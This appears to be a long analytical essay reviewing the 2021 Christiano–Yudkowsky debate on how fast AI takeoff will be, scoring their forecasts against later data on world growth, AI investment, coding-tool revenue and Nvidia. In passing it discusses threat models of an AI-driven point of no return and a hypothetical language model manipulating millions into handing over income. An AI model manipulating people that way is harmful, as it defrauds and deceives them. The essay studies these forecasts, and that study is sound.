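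Christiano expected to win partly for what he called boring reasons, because he understood modern AI better. If he won a wager on next year's language benchmarks for that reason, his win would be weak evidence about takeoff. An ideal question would give an advantage to someone who believes in gradual progress, but none to someone who simply knows the field better. The two men never found a way to identify such questions.

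Yudkowsky suggested that the two men would find it easier to disagree if neither could see the graphs and each knew only a quantity's value in, say, 2010 and 2011. Each would then have to forecast from his general picture of the world instead of from the data. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this would be difficult because they would also have to know little about the subject already.

### Money, numbers and what each man cared about

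The two also wanted to forecast different things. Christiano liked to bet on numbers because he expected to disagree with Yudkowsky about almost any number they picked. Yudkowsky said, "I don't think I know numbers." He cared much less than Christiano about how much money went into a chip company and had not tried to become an expert on such questions. Christiano admitted that bets on numbers might mostly reveal who had looked up more facts.

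Their exchange about machine translation and romantic chatbots shows the mismatch. Yudkowsky would not have been especially surprised if either suddenly became good enough for new uses. He doubted that profits would jump as a result, since competitors might drive prices down or a firm like Google might give the product away. Christiano wanted to know what probability "not especially surprised" meant. He also thought a new use mattered to the argument only if the product's first version had a large impact, before a big laboratory had spent years improving it.

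Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a bet on romantic chatbots and self-driving cars. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if the chatbots earned a billion dollars a year before self-driving cars earned ten billion. Yudkowsky's rough impression was that chatbots would reach a billion before AI had "freedom of the road." But he worried that a restricted form of self-driving might earn ten billion anyway in some lightly regulated niche, and Christiano did not know what "freedom of the road" meant. They leaned in opposite directions, but they gave no probabilities and did not agree on an event to bet on.

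Codex raised a related problem. Yudkowsky thought someone might talk him into a bet in which Christiano predicted how the technology would develop and Yudkowsky bet on every other outcome, which would suit his broad forecast. Christiano objected that he was no more surprised than Yudkowsky when a product failed to make money. Only big jumps in value surprised him, so the bet would have to be about whether revenue exceeded some threshold. Yudkowsky replied that revenue might not jump even if the technology did, because sellers in a competitive market can earn far less than the value they create.

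### A growth bet that only one man could win in time

World output seemed a natural subject for a bet because Christiano's definition of takeoff depends on it. On the first night he proposed a bet that gross world product would grow by 10 percent in a single year before AI destroyed the world. He immediately saw the flaw: "but you don't get to win until doom". Christiano would win as soon as such a year occurred. Until then the bet would stay open, because growth could still speed up the following year. Yudkowsky could therefore win only once AI had destroyed the world, when nobody would be left to pay him or learn from the result.

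Besides the problem of payment, a year without rapid growth would do little to separate the two views. Christiano did not say that rapid growth would come soon, so such a year was about as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's (a likelihood ratio close to one). Yudkowsky saw a little value in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but he expected things to be clearer by then with or without a bet.

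Someone who expects the world to end can still bet money on it by taking the stake now and paying back more later if the world has not ended. The comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* discuss a bet of this kind. As one commenter describes it, the pessimist can send a sum to a campaign group today by locking up twice that amount, which he expects never to see again. Other comments discuss how to secure the debt. One participant reports that a lawyer told someone a court would not enforce a contract secured against a house, and the only loans open to the pessimist required cryptocurrency as collateral and cost about 10 percent a year.

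Paying the pessimist in advance makes a bet on doom attractive to both parties, but the payment does not depend on events, so it gives no early evidence about which view is right. Christiano also distinguished betting for money from betting for credit. When betting for money, he said, he would consider how much a dollar was worth in each possible future. Someone who expects enormous growth, or no future at all, may therefore accept or refuse a bet for reasons other than how likely they think the outcome is.

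Yudkowsky tried to correct the imbalance by asking Christiano for the least impressive thing that AI could not do before world output had doubled within a four-year period. If AI did it sooner, Christiano would have lost while there was still time to notice. Christiano answered that he ruled out only things that would themselves have caused the doubling. Yudkowsky called this reply overly valid, because it followed directly from Christiano's premises and ruled out nothing else. When Christiano gave examples, such as factories that could build more factories in under two years, Yudkowsky expected the world to end well before they appeared.

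A full Turing test could not serve as a bet for the same reason. Christiano meant a test in which skilled judges try hard to tell the AI from a human and learn from repeated attempts. He did not expect an AI to pass before the four-year doubling, and Yudkowsky did not expect one to pass before the end. Since Yudkowsky also expected the end to come before any such doubling, neither predicted an early pass that would count against the other's view.

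### The basket of benchmarks

Yudkowsky did expect some trends to break upwards in the years before the end, but he could not say which ones. He said he could not have picked out Go in 2015. To bet against Christiano then, he would have needed a portfolio of many trends.

Cotra proposed a bet to Yudkowsky based on a basket of performance measures, plotting how each improves as models get larger. Yudkowsky would bet that more than a certain number of these trends would break upwards within two or three years. With eight measures and the probabilities from Christiano's example, Christiano would expect about 0.3 breaks and Yudkowsky about one. In the simplest version, they would bet on whether any trend would break, which Christiano would give a 28 percent chance and Yudkowsky 64 percent. Neither would have to say which trend would break. Cotra offered to find someone to do the legwork, and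 was puzzled that Yudkowsky did not like the idea more.

Yudkowsky was nervous about what Christiano would count as a break in a trend. He imagined pointing out that AI was taking less and less time to go from human to superhuman level in each new field. Christiano would accept this trend and bet on its continuing. Yudkowsky would protest that it was *his* trend and that Christiano ought to predict a constant time, and Christiano would reply that he was allowed to follow trends like any superforecaster. A sudden advance in one field would then break that field's own trend but exactly fit the trend across fields.

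Cotra proposed leaving calendar time out of the bet. Christiano would predict that a model ten times larger, from the same family, would perform as well as the existing curve implied. This would fix the trend in advance, and a new method that got the same performance from a much smaller model would count as a break. She also suggested that Yudkowsky could bet against this method of forecasting instead of against Christiano's judgement, which might adapt to the data. Christiano thought it safer for the bet to be against his own view, and he was willing to accept any way of measuring how many things broke upwards from their trends.

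Yudkowsky's other objection was more serious. He said he is more confident that a trend will continue once people can measure it with a benchmark, partly because researchers work to raise the score whether or not the underlying ability keeps pace. He expected people's own sense of a system's intelligence to be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on. So the measures best suited to settling a bet were the ones on which he was most inclined to agree with Christiano. Cotra's design does not solve this, because the benchmarks it adds are also measures he distrusts.

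Christiano feared a similar quarrel, in which none of the tracked measures would jump but Yudkowsky would point to new applications nobody had thought of measuring. Christiano would say that these applications were not very valuable, while Yudkowsky would see them as small versions of a world-ending AI arriving out of nowhere.

Still, it was possible to define a break. In his LessWrong comments, Christiano passed on a suggestion from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy to take ten quantities and count how many have a year with four times as much change as any previous year. Anyone could apply that rule without deciding which side could claim which trend. Christiano also made other suggestions, such as naming pairs of abilities and betting on which of each pair AI would acquire first.

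Yudkowsky and Christiano did not both put numbers on the basket of trends. Yudkowsky said he might want to buy insurance on a portfolio of trends if Christiano sold it for less than Yudkowsky thought reasonable. Christiano was happy to sell, and said he would give better than market odds on sharp rises. Yudkowsky then said he might not take such a bet himself, but that other people might look at Christiano's prices and be surprised at how unpredictable Christiano thought the world was. He suspected that Christiano would stop offering anything he wanted to buy as soon as the terms became concrete. Christiano thought they were getting stuck before that stage, because Yudkowsky was not giving any probabilities to compare with his own.

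That seems a fair description of the basket negotiations. Yudkowsky may have been right that the two forecasts would have been too close to bet on, but they never carried out the exercise that would have tested this. Cotra's first version, which asked only about the curve of performance against model size, would have been an easy way to find out. She asked Yudkowsky whether he would expect a faster break than Christiano did on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, or whether he would prefer six benchmarks to one. He said he would first want to know that Christiano's forecast was not the same default he would use himself.

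### The cost of research, and a looser record

A good forecast takes work. Christiano said he would probably spend a few hours on a question if it was one of a handful they would bet on. Yudkowsky decided that he should not put effort into learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields just to prove himself, even if doing so gained him prestige. Christiano thought that was fair. Each man could also have asked Shulman or other experts, but then the bet might have tested who got better advice.

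Christiano proposed that he and Yudkowsky state their forecasts in public, let well-informed people point out facts they had missed, and then revise. Each forecast would then take less work and depend less on a single fact. Yudkowsky preferred to test their intuitions against each other before either had done any research. The proposals are compatible, and Christiano later suggested keeping both the first guesses and the revised ones so that readers could judge them separately.

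On September 21, when they still had no bet, Yudkowsky suggested an alternative he called less epistemically virtuous. They would talk at length about where they expected various kinds of AI to go over the next three years, and someone would review the conversation afterward. If one man made a prediction and the other gave it a thumbs-up, its success would count for neither. This rule applies the likelihood ratio informally, since a thumbs-up means that the other view gave the event about the same probability. Christiano thought the exercise would provide a significant part of the value of betting.

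Cotra wanted a spreadsheet because chat transcripts are painful to read and harder to score. Yudkowsky feared that a spreadsheet would take too much effort to ever get made, and joked that they could later pay people to turn the chat into one. They tried the chat method at once, and soon found that one man's guess could influence the other's. After Christiano said how far he expected costs to fall when machines replaced workers, Yudkowsky complained that he could no longer tell what his own estimate would have been. They then hid some of their numbers until the other had answered.

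The record contains definite expectations. Christiano expected robot cars and trucks everywhere, half as much human labour in manufacturing, and another halving in warehouses. He expected the manufacturing change to have only modest effects on total output. Yudkowsky was not shocked by a fully automated car factory, as long as other firms supplied the metal and chips. But most of these statements have neither a date nor a probability. A reviewer can say whose expectations seem closer to the present, but any score depends on a guess about how confident each man was.

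### Working backwards from the end

Yudkowsky said that going straight to a bet was too ambitious when they had not yet worked out where they disagreed. Their pictures of the final period seemed to differ, so he suggested starting there and working backward, asking at each step whose predicted world an event would feel more like.

He first named some observations that would favor Christiano's view. If someone invested more than about $50 billion in a single AI model, he would feel at least slightly more like he was living in the "Paulverse". He would feel this much more strongly at $10 trillion, and guessed that spending on that scale was perhaps twenty times more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. Another sign would be ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year. He considered all of these possible under his own model, but more likely under Christiano's.

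A ratio of twenty is more than four bits of evidence, as much as 34 of the non-events in Christiano's example. Working backwards from the end can therefore produce much stronger evidence than a basket of benchmarks. However, the most informative events tend to come late. Earlier events are more useful as warnings, but their two probabilities are usually closer together.

Yudkowsky's concessions also had the same flaw as the growth bet. They were events that would prove Christiano right, but their absence proved little because he had not said when they would happen. Yudkowsky said Christiano therefore owed him a little in return, and asked him to name events that would make him worry he was in the "Eliezerverse", even if his model did not rule them out. Yudkowsky suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as the kind of achievement that might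 arrive without any economic build-up.

Christiano was not very surprised by that example, but he offered three others that would worry him. In the first, AI seems able to run an automated factory that builds factories, yet nobody is using it or its economic effect is very mild. In the second, AI can fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving it is still small. In the third, a DeepMind demonstration creates ten times as much value as the company's research had cost. All three describe a gap between what AI can do and what people have already spent on it or gained from it. Such a gap is closer to the disagreement than a benchmark score is, though a judge would still have to decide what an AI "seemed able" to do.

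The method worked better than searching for bets directly. By the end of the discussion, Yudkowsky was increasingly optimistic that they had some idea of what it would mean not to be in Christiano's world, mainly because Christiano had said how large a gain from one clever idea would surprise him. But Yudkowsky did not think they had enough signs to tell people, many years before the end, which world they were in.

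### Who was unwilling to bet?

People on LessWrong later argued about the shortage of bets. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote that he was frustrated by how rarely people bet or made quantitative predictions about existential risk from AI. He said Christiano's attempts to get Yudkowsky to bet had achieved little or nothing. He considered the one bet they recorded, on the Mathematical Olympiad, weak and unrelated to existential risk. Christiano's readiness to bet had made Turner take him much more seriously.

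Bensinger replied that this did not seem an honest summary. He said Yudkowsky thinks it is easier to predict where AI will end up than how it will get there, much as someone could use physics to foresee a Moon probe without knowing what rockets would do in five years. Since Christiano is the one who claims to know how AI will get there, Bensinger argued, Christiano should write down a large set of predictions that follow from smooth progress. Yudkowsky, who expects more surprises, would be willing to bet weakly against the set as a whole. Bensinger said Yudkowsky had repeatedly proposed this and had also spent many hours looking for bets, although he was more interested in understanding the disagreement.

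Turner thought the reply supported him. A lack of special insight into the near future would explain why Yudkowsky did not bet, but it would not show that he had been willing to. Turner asked for a concrete bet that Yudkowsky had made or offered and Christiano had refused. He also objected that the proposed set of predictions would test only Christiano, whose performance Yudkowsky could then judge by a private standard. He would have preferred a formal proposal that scored both men, for example by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes. He gave no credit for trying, because a community that rewards the appearance of trying is easy to exploit.

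Bensinger is right that a broad forecast can beat a narrow one. Suppose Christiano gives 90 percent to a quantity staying within some range, and Yudkowsky gives 60 percent. If it stays inside, the result favors Christiano by a factor of 1.5, and if it leaves, the result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 4. Yudkowsky doesn't have to say where it would go, but he does have to say 60 percent. Uncertainty about the path is a reason to choose wide ranges and middling probabilities, and people can score those as easily as confident ones.

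The logs also support only part of Bensinger's account of the portfolio. Yudkowsky kept asking Christiano for narrower predictions, and Christiano listed kinds of questions more often than he gave answers to them. But when Christiano agreed to sell insurance against upward breaks, Yudkowsky said he might not buy it. In the conversations published by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano never turned down a definite bet that Yudkowsky offered.

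The two sides also disagreed about how much could have been learned from a series of bets. In another LessWrong exchange, Bensinger guessed that a hundred narrow predictions about benchmarks from each leading figure would supply between 1 and 10 percent of the evidence about how well those people reason about powerful AI. He made an exception for someone who predicted machine learning extremely well for years. That would show the field to be more predictable than he and Yudkowsky believed, and would change their minds considerably, but he was fairly sure that neither of them knew how to predict it that well. Christiano thought his near-term forecasts and his beliefs about powerful AI came from the same understanding of the field, so accurate forecasts should count as evidence for those beliefs too.

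Turner and Christiano have the stronger argument on that narrower question. In the comments on the Olympiad, Yudkowsky gave a probability, Christiano gave a much lower one, and they had a bet.

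## Economic growth, investment and revenue

Christiano and Yudkowsky's only bet was on the Mathematical Olympiad, but they said far more about growth, spending and sales. Christiano gave figures for all three, while Yudkowsky mostly described which outcomes would surprise him. The table compares their statements from 2021 and early 2022 with later figures.

| Subject | What they expected | What happened | Which view it favours |
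|---|---|---|---|
| World growth | Christiano: over 25% chance of four straight years above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky: on trend until the end | A little over 3% a year | Neither much so far |
| Total spending on AI | Christiano: trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky: far less | Three firms planned about $500 billion of capital spending for 2026 | Gradualist |
| Spending on one project | Yudkowsky: above $50 billion slightly favours Christiano, $10 trillion strongly | Data-centre programmes are well above $50 billion, disclosed training costs well below | Gradualist, weakly |
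| Coding tools | Christiano: under $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly. Yudkowsky: anything from stagnation to a leap | One tool reached $2.5 billion a year by February 2026 | Discontinuity, weakly |
| Machine translation | Christiano: about $100 million a year, roughly doubling | General chatbots translate at no extra charge | Neither |
| Companion chatbots and self-driving cars | Christiano: surprised if chatbots earn $1 billion a year before cars earn $10 billion. Yudkowsky leaned the other way | Both well short in 2025, on the figures available | Undecided |
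| Nvidia | Christiano: would lose ground to other AI-exposed firms. Yudkowsky: no forecast | Market value rose about ninefold in four years | Neither, but Christiano was wrong |

### World output

Christiano's forecast of four years of 10 percent growth is milder than his definition of a slow takeoff, in which output doubles over four years. The forecast implies a 46 percent rise in output, while doubling requires growth of 19 percent a year. He proposed the forecast in a LessWrong comment as the basis for a bet with Yudkowsky, on condition that the growth felt to both men like the result of automation. Yudkowsky would win once it was clear that four such years could not happen before the end, for instance if growth jumped from below 10 percent one year to 50 percent the next. Christiano admitted that these terms were somewhat arbitrary and still left Yudkowsky almost no way to win in time.

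Yudkowsky remembered normal growth as 5 percent, but Christiano looked it up and found 3 to 4 percent since 2010. Yudkowsky also worried that a year might reach 10 percent growth only because a pandemic had lowered output the year before, and he wanted to exclude such years. One LessWrong commenter suggested counting a year only if output is 10 percent above every earlier year. World output rose by about 6 percent in 2021, but because it had fallen by about 3 percent in 2020, it ended up only about 3 percent above its 2019 level.

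The International Monetary Fund estimates that growth since then has been a little over 3 percent a year, and in January 2026 it forecast about the same for that year. Yudkowsky expected this, but Christiano also expected roughly this for the 2020s. Suppose Christiano had given a 3 percent chance to a year of AI-driven growth above 10 percent by now, and Yudkowsky had given it no chance. The absence of such a year would then favour Yudkowsky's view by a factor of 1/0.97, or about 1.03.

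Growth figures are more informative when combined with a date for powerful AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made this point in a comment on the 2021 debate. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, he wrote, then on Christiano's view the economy should double over 2025 to 2028 and again in 2029. He saw no sign that this was about to happen. He recalled Christiano saying that if such AI came within ten years, takeoff would probably be fast.

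Half of Kokotajlo's window has now passed. After two years of 3 percent growth, output would have to rise by 37 percent in each of 2027 and 2028 to complete the doubling. Human-level AI by 2030 now looks very hard to reconcile with a gradual takeoff by Christiano's definition. Someone who expected both could still expect a gradual takeoff with human-level AI after 2030, or keep the 2030 date and accept a faster takeoff. Another participant in these discussions had found AI progress mildly smoother than expected, but was still willing to bet at two to one that the four-year doubling would not come first.

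One reason the large AI boom has had so little visible effect on world growth is the size of the world economy. World output is about $115 trillion a year, so an industry that added $1 trillion in one year without displacing other output would raise growth by less than one percentage point. Another reason is that production needs many inputs at once. Suppose AI took over, at no cost, work that occupies 10 percent of the world's labour, and everyone it displaced found equally productive work elsewhere. Output would rise by about 11 percent (1/0.9). If that took five years, annual growth would be about two percentage points higher, well short of Christiano's threshold.

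Yudkowsky gave a version of this argument on September 21, 2021. Christiano and colleagues record him calling world output one of the smoothest measures he knew, because it adds up so many small things and because a bottleneck at the next stage of production limits the effect of a gain at the one before. He also doubted, less confidently, that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output much.

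The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. The boom also raised interest rates and electricity prices, which held back other spending, so growth without it would not necessarily have been close to zero. Still, the figures show that one sector can grow very fast while total output stays near its usual path.

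Yudkowsky said his model allowed AI of the current kind to spread into enough separate industries to produce 10 percent growth before the end, but that this would sound much more like Christiano's world than his. He named quick success at the Mathematical Olympiad as an early sign for his own view. AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025, and world growth had not accelerated before then.

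### Spending on AI

Christiano made much bolder predictions about investment. In September 2021 he estimated annual spending at around $100 billion on hardware research and development and around $10 billion on AI research. He expected the total to reach something more like trillions, spent mostly in the hope of future profit. Yudkowsky and Christiano record that by things getting crazy, he meant hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google on automating AI research, a massive expansion of chip manufacturing that bids up the price of its inputs, and soaring company valuations that finance it all.

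Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI could earn huge profits that bureaucracies could not effectively forbid, as Bitcoin had. For example, he could imagine a copied language model talking hundreds of millions of people into handing over much of their income, but he did not think this likely.

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, three of the largest investors, had combined capital spending of about $175 billion in 2024 and about $295 billion in 2025. At the start of 2026, they planned to spend about $500 billion that year. Much of this pays for AI data centres, though it also covers warehouses and ordinary computing. Memory-chip prices rose steeply from late 2025 as data centres competed for supply, which fits Christiano's remark about inputs.

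Investment also came before profits. OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money in 2025, while investors valued each at more than $100 billion. Yudkowsky had expected that profits would have to come first, so this is among the clearest points in Christiano's favour.

The pace of investment matters as well as the amount. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, because one project could then get far ahead before others had tried. The three firms' spending instead grew by a factor of about 1.7 in 2025, and their plans implied about the same growth in 2026, which is very fast for companies of their size but steady.

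Yudkowsky's own threshold needs more care. His mark of $50 billion applied to spending on "particular AGI megaprojects" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). A megaproject could be the training of one model or a whole programme of research and construction, and the two readings give different answers:

- **A whole programme.** In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. Even a fraction of that passes the threshold.
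- **One model.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. Both figures are far below $50 billion.

The broad reading also allows a rough estimate of how strong the evidence is. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 1 at $50 billion and rises by the same factor with each tenfold increase, reaching Yudkowsky's figure of 20 at $10 trillion. A $500 billion project would then favour Christiano's view by between three and four to one. Yudkowsky did not propose this curve, and the true ratio should be lower because a plan is weaker evidence than money already spent.

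Christiano's numbers for the same question were larger but less independent. In an example he had kept hidden from Yudkowsky, Google spent $100 billion training one model while the whole industry spent far more. He later estimated that everything needed to build transformative AI, including chips and data centres, would cost about $10 trillion, but only after reading Yudkowsky's guess that he would give that figure. In his growth-bet comment, he said he did not expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on training one model until after humanity had faced the risk from misaligned AI, so the absence of such a project is not evidence against his view. He thought he gave $1 billion training runs a much higher probability than Yudkowsky did, and Amodei's statement suggests that they arrived within about three years.

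The spending supports Christiano's account of the build-up, but it doesn't show that the last step will come from the well-funded part of the field. Yudkowsky thought the decisive prototype could come from elsewhere even if a trillion dollars went into what looked like AI research.

Company valuations are weaker evidence still. Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky's view implied that AI companies would never reach tens of trillions of dollars before the end. Yudkowsky did not answer directly, but said he believed a colleague who broadly shared his outlook had bought shares in AI companies. By late 2025 the seven largest American technology firms were together worth around $20 trillion. Their value also comes from phones, advertising and online shops, and nobody can say exactly how much of it reflects expectations about AI.

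### Coding tools

Christiano's most precise revenue forecast was about Codex. In September 2021 he considered it an impressive demonstration but still not useful, and he expected its annual revenue to double each year from a starting point below $10 million.

GitHub Copilot, the first widely sold product based on Codex, went on general sale in June 2022. The next table starts Christiano's forecast from that date, using its upper limit of $10 million, and compares it with the sales of tools for which rough figures are known.

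| Date | Christiano's forecast | Annual revenue of a leading tool | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $25 million | GitHub Copilot: about $120 million | 5 |
| November 2025 | $107 million | Cursor and Claude Code: about $1 billion each | 9 |
| February 2026 | $127 million | Claude Code: about $2.5 billion | 20 |

The Copilot figure is an estimate based on Microsoft's report of just over a million paying users and the basic price of $10 a month. For the other products, the companies reported annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing product, this is well above its revenue over the past year. Cursor is a code editor made by the start-up Anysphere, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Adding their revenues would count some money twice, because Cursor pays Anthropic and others for the models it uses. OpenAI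 withdrew the original Codex in 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for a coding agent. Its revenue is hard to separate from ChatGPT's because OpenAI includes it in ChatGPT subscriptions.

The increase from $10 million in June 2022 to $2.5 billion in February 2026 is 250-fold in 44 months, or a factor of about 4.5 a year. Most of the growth in excess of Christiano's doubling came late in that period. From Copilot's estimated $120 million to the first billion-dollar tools, the factor was about 2.8 a year, not far above his figure. But Cursor grew from $100 million to $1 billion between January and November 2025, and Claude Code, which Anthropic first released in February 2025, grew by a factor of two and a half in the three months after November.

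Starting the forecast in September 2021 would raise its figure for February 2026 to about $214 million, still less than a tenth of the actual figure. Christiano correctly predicted that the first version would earn little and that improvement would make it valuable, but this happened faster than he expected, which counts against the gradualist view. He had told Yudkowsky that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had earned almost as much in recent years. Coding tools were already a real business in 2024, but they earned only a small fraction of what they earned in early 2026.

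Yudkowsky deserves some credit for saying that if he were betting on a big jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated industry "like Codex or anime waifus" (romantic chatbots). His broad forecast for Codex also allowed for a leap within two years. The leap took about four years, and he attached no probability to it, so nobody can calculate how much credit he earned.

Company-wide revenue shows the same acceleration. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) gives revenue growth in 2025 of 200 to 300 percent for OpenAI and around 800 percent, or ninefold, for Anthropic. According to the post, Anthropic's growth could have been a smaller firm catching up. Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. By early May, a report put the company's revenue close to $45 billion a year, about 1.5 times the level of a month earlier.

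Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025, then sped up to a pace of tripling every quarter, which would multiply it by 81 in a year. Because 81 is nine squared, the revenue line on a logarithmic graph became twice as steep. The post calls it stupid to project the faster pace over the rest of the year. Even the 2025 pace could not last, because revenue of $45 billion growing ninefold each year would exceed the world's present economic output in under four years.

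The rise in Anthropic's revenue is a trend break by any ordinary standard, and neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano predicted it. It fits Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden jumps better than Christiano's expectation of yearly doublings. But companies had already been selling this kind of product for years, in an industry with several well-funded competitors, and it brought in tens of billions of dollars before any takeoff. Yudkowsky's account of an economy largely closed to AI gave no reason to expect that. Some of Anthropic's new revenue probably also came from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival, so industry revenue should grow more smoothly than one firm's.

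### Why revenue and ability come apart

Revenue can jump while ability improves smoothly, because many products are worthless below some level of reliability. If a programming job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes 12 percent of such jobs. At 95 percent it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. Accuracy per step has risen by only nine percentage points, but a customer who had to redo nearly every job can now hand most of them to the system.

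Yudkowsky used self-driving cars to make a similar point in the September 21 discussion. He argued that a car that handles 99 percent of road situations is almost worthless unless someone builds a new city where only such cars use the roads. He thought a society willing to build those cities would already be making large gains from existing technology. Christiano agreed that incomplete systems earn little, but thought GPT-3 lacked applications mainly because it was "still really dumb".

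Revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to AI ability. Christiano expected both usefulness and profit to rise smoothly, but acknowledged that the size of each step would depend on when a company chose to release something. If a firm has too few chips to serve everyone who wants its product, its revenue also depends on when data centres open.

Conversely, ability can improve without raising revenue if nobody can charge for it. In 2021 Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth something like $100 million a year and would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. He expected most of the total growth, measured in multiples, to come in years when revenue less than tripled. General chatbots now translate well at no extra charge, so sales of translation software are a poor guide to how good machine translation has become. Yudkowsky was right to doubt that sellers could charge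 high prices, and there is now no clear way to test Christiano's forecast.

Companion chatbots have earned less than either man's remarks suggested. Yudkowsky thought that by 2031 they might be a $100 billion industry and the subject of a loud moral panic. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app sales, expected companion apps to take in about $120 million in 2025. That figure excludes general chatbots that people use for company. Yudkowsky also suspected that Chinese sales might already have passed $1 billion in 2021, though he had not checked. Controversy has arrived sooner than large revenues. Parents were suing the chatbot company Character.AI by 2024, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in 2025.

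Self-driving cars have not come close to $10 billion in annual revenue either. At $20 a ride, a taxi service would need nearly ten million rides a week to earn that much. Waymo, the largest American operator, gave about 15 million rides in all of 2025, which would be $300 million at the same price. Christiano had thought it very likely that self-driving cars would be in broad use before the final stage. Yudkowsky imagined that the company that ended the world could also have built a true self-driving car, with regulators still a few years from approving it when everyone died. Regulators have already allowed driverless taxis in several American cities, though approval has been slow and partial.

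### Nvidia and the strength of competition

Christiano's clearest wrong prediction was about Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) train most AI models. He said Nvidia sold its chips at a tenfold markup and that the lead that allowed this would not last. He argued that Google had caught up quickly with its own chips, and that Nvidia had faced little competition because the market had been small. He expected customers to move away from GPUs eventually, and Nvidia to fall relative to other companies exposed to AI, even if its shares did well in a general boom. When Yudkowsky asked which companies he meant, he suggested TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and others.

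He had already made a similar bet over the previous year by moving most of his own Nvidia investment into other semiconductor firms, which rose 50 percent while Nvidia rose 70 percent. He told Yudkowsky that the loss relative to Nvidia made him like the bet even more for the following year.

Between September 2021 and October 2025, Nvidia's market value rose roughly ninefold, from about $550 billion to $5 trillion, while TSMC's rose about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, also rose, from about 65 percent in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to about 75 percent three years later. So, on average, its prices went from about three times direct cost to about four times.

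Yudkowsky made no forecast. He said that a wise reader should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, and Christiano answered that Yudkowsky could not claim afterwards to have been proved right. Under that rule, the failure somewhat reduces Christiano's credit as a forecaster without adding to Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky remarked at the time that Nvidia's lasting lead in chips, with a tenfold markup, seemed to fit poorly with Christiano's view. Christiano's case for gradualism relies on competitors crowding into any valuable part of AI, so that no one stays far ahead for long. Everyone knew these chips were valuable, and some of the world's richest companies were trying to replace them, yet Nvidia's margin widened for years. A commercial lead in chips is far from a decisive lead in AI, and Nvidia achieved its lead by selling to all the competing laboratories. Still, the episode is a reason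 to doubt that heavy investment removes large advantages quickly.

### How strongly revenue counts against a fast takeoff

In a 2023 LessWrong comment, Christiano tried to calculate what AI revenue implied for the dispute. He guessed that large general-purpose deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion that year and were on track for $10 billion in two or three years, if not sooner. OpenAI's annualized revenue alone passed $10 billion in June 2025.

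He imagines someone who expects a fast takeoff but is unsure how large AI's yearly impact will be just before it. That person spreads their probability evenly over the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue has passed the first two steps by reaching $1 billion, which that person would have given a probability of only 2/3. Under the gradualist view, reaching this level was nearly certain, so the likelihood ratio is 3/2 in favour of gradualism.

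The ratio rises with revenue. It is 2 at $10 billion, and would be 3 at $100 billion and 6 at $1 trillion. Anthropic's $45 billion alone gives about 2.6. Christiano was willing to raise the upper limit to $100 trillion, which lowers this to about 2.1.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks takeoff will probably be fast, objected that the early steps were never in doubt. He wrote that translation alone is a $60 billion industry and that tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. In his view, no sensible person would have predicted that AI would stall below $1 billion, so passing that mark shouldn't change anyone's mind. Starting the range at $1 billion instead of $10 million accounts for his objection. Only four steps then remain, and $45 billion gives a ratio of 1.7.

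Byrnes thought AI of the present kind might become as important as the internet or the car and then level off, mostly helping skilled people instead of replacing them, until a different kind of system arrived. Christiano asked him where the plateau would be, and what principle would make an impact of $1 trillion possible but $10 trillion impossible. After a week of thought, Byrnes had reasons to expect a plateau, which he mostly kept private, but no figure. Christiano said the evidence so far had raised his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world from 25 to 50 percent, which triples the odds.

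The exact ratios depend on a range that Christiano chose for his opponents, and Byrnes rejected it as a description of his own view. But anyone who expects little economic impact before takeoff must assume some limit on revenue before then, and each tenfold rise in revenue rules out some of the possible limits. On these assumptions, the evidence up to mid-2026 favors the gradualist view by about one bit. Growth from $100 billion to $10 trillion would provide much more evidence, because the two views differ mainly over that range.

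### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Before the 2021 conversations, Kokotajlo had criticized the growth test itself in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), arguing that economic growth is only loosely connected to what people want to know about takeoff. He thought the most important event was the point of no return, when those trying to steer the outcome lose most of their ability to do so. He argued that this could come before growth accelerates, for example if AI gave one group a decisive advantage in research or persuasion while most of the economy had yet to adopt it. The same rate of growth could also occur with or without the features that would make a slow takeoff safer, such as clear warnings, wide awareness of the danger and many competing projects.

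The argument that takeoff can be well under way while output stays on trend fits Yudkowsky's comment that caring about GDP still felt alien to him. It also weakens any evidence he might draw from steady growth. If the argument is right, 3 percent growth in 2026 is not evidence against a gradual build-up.

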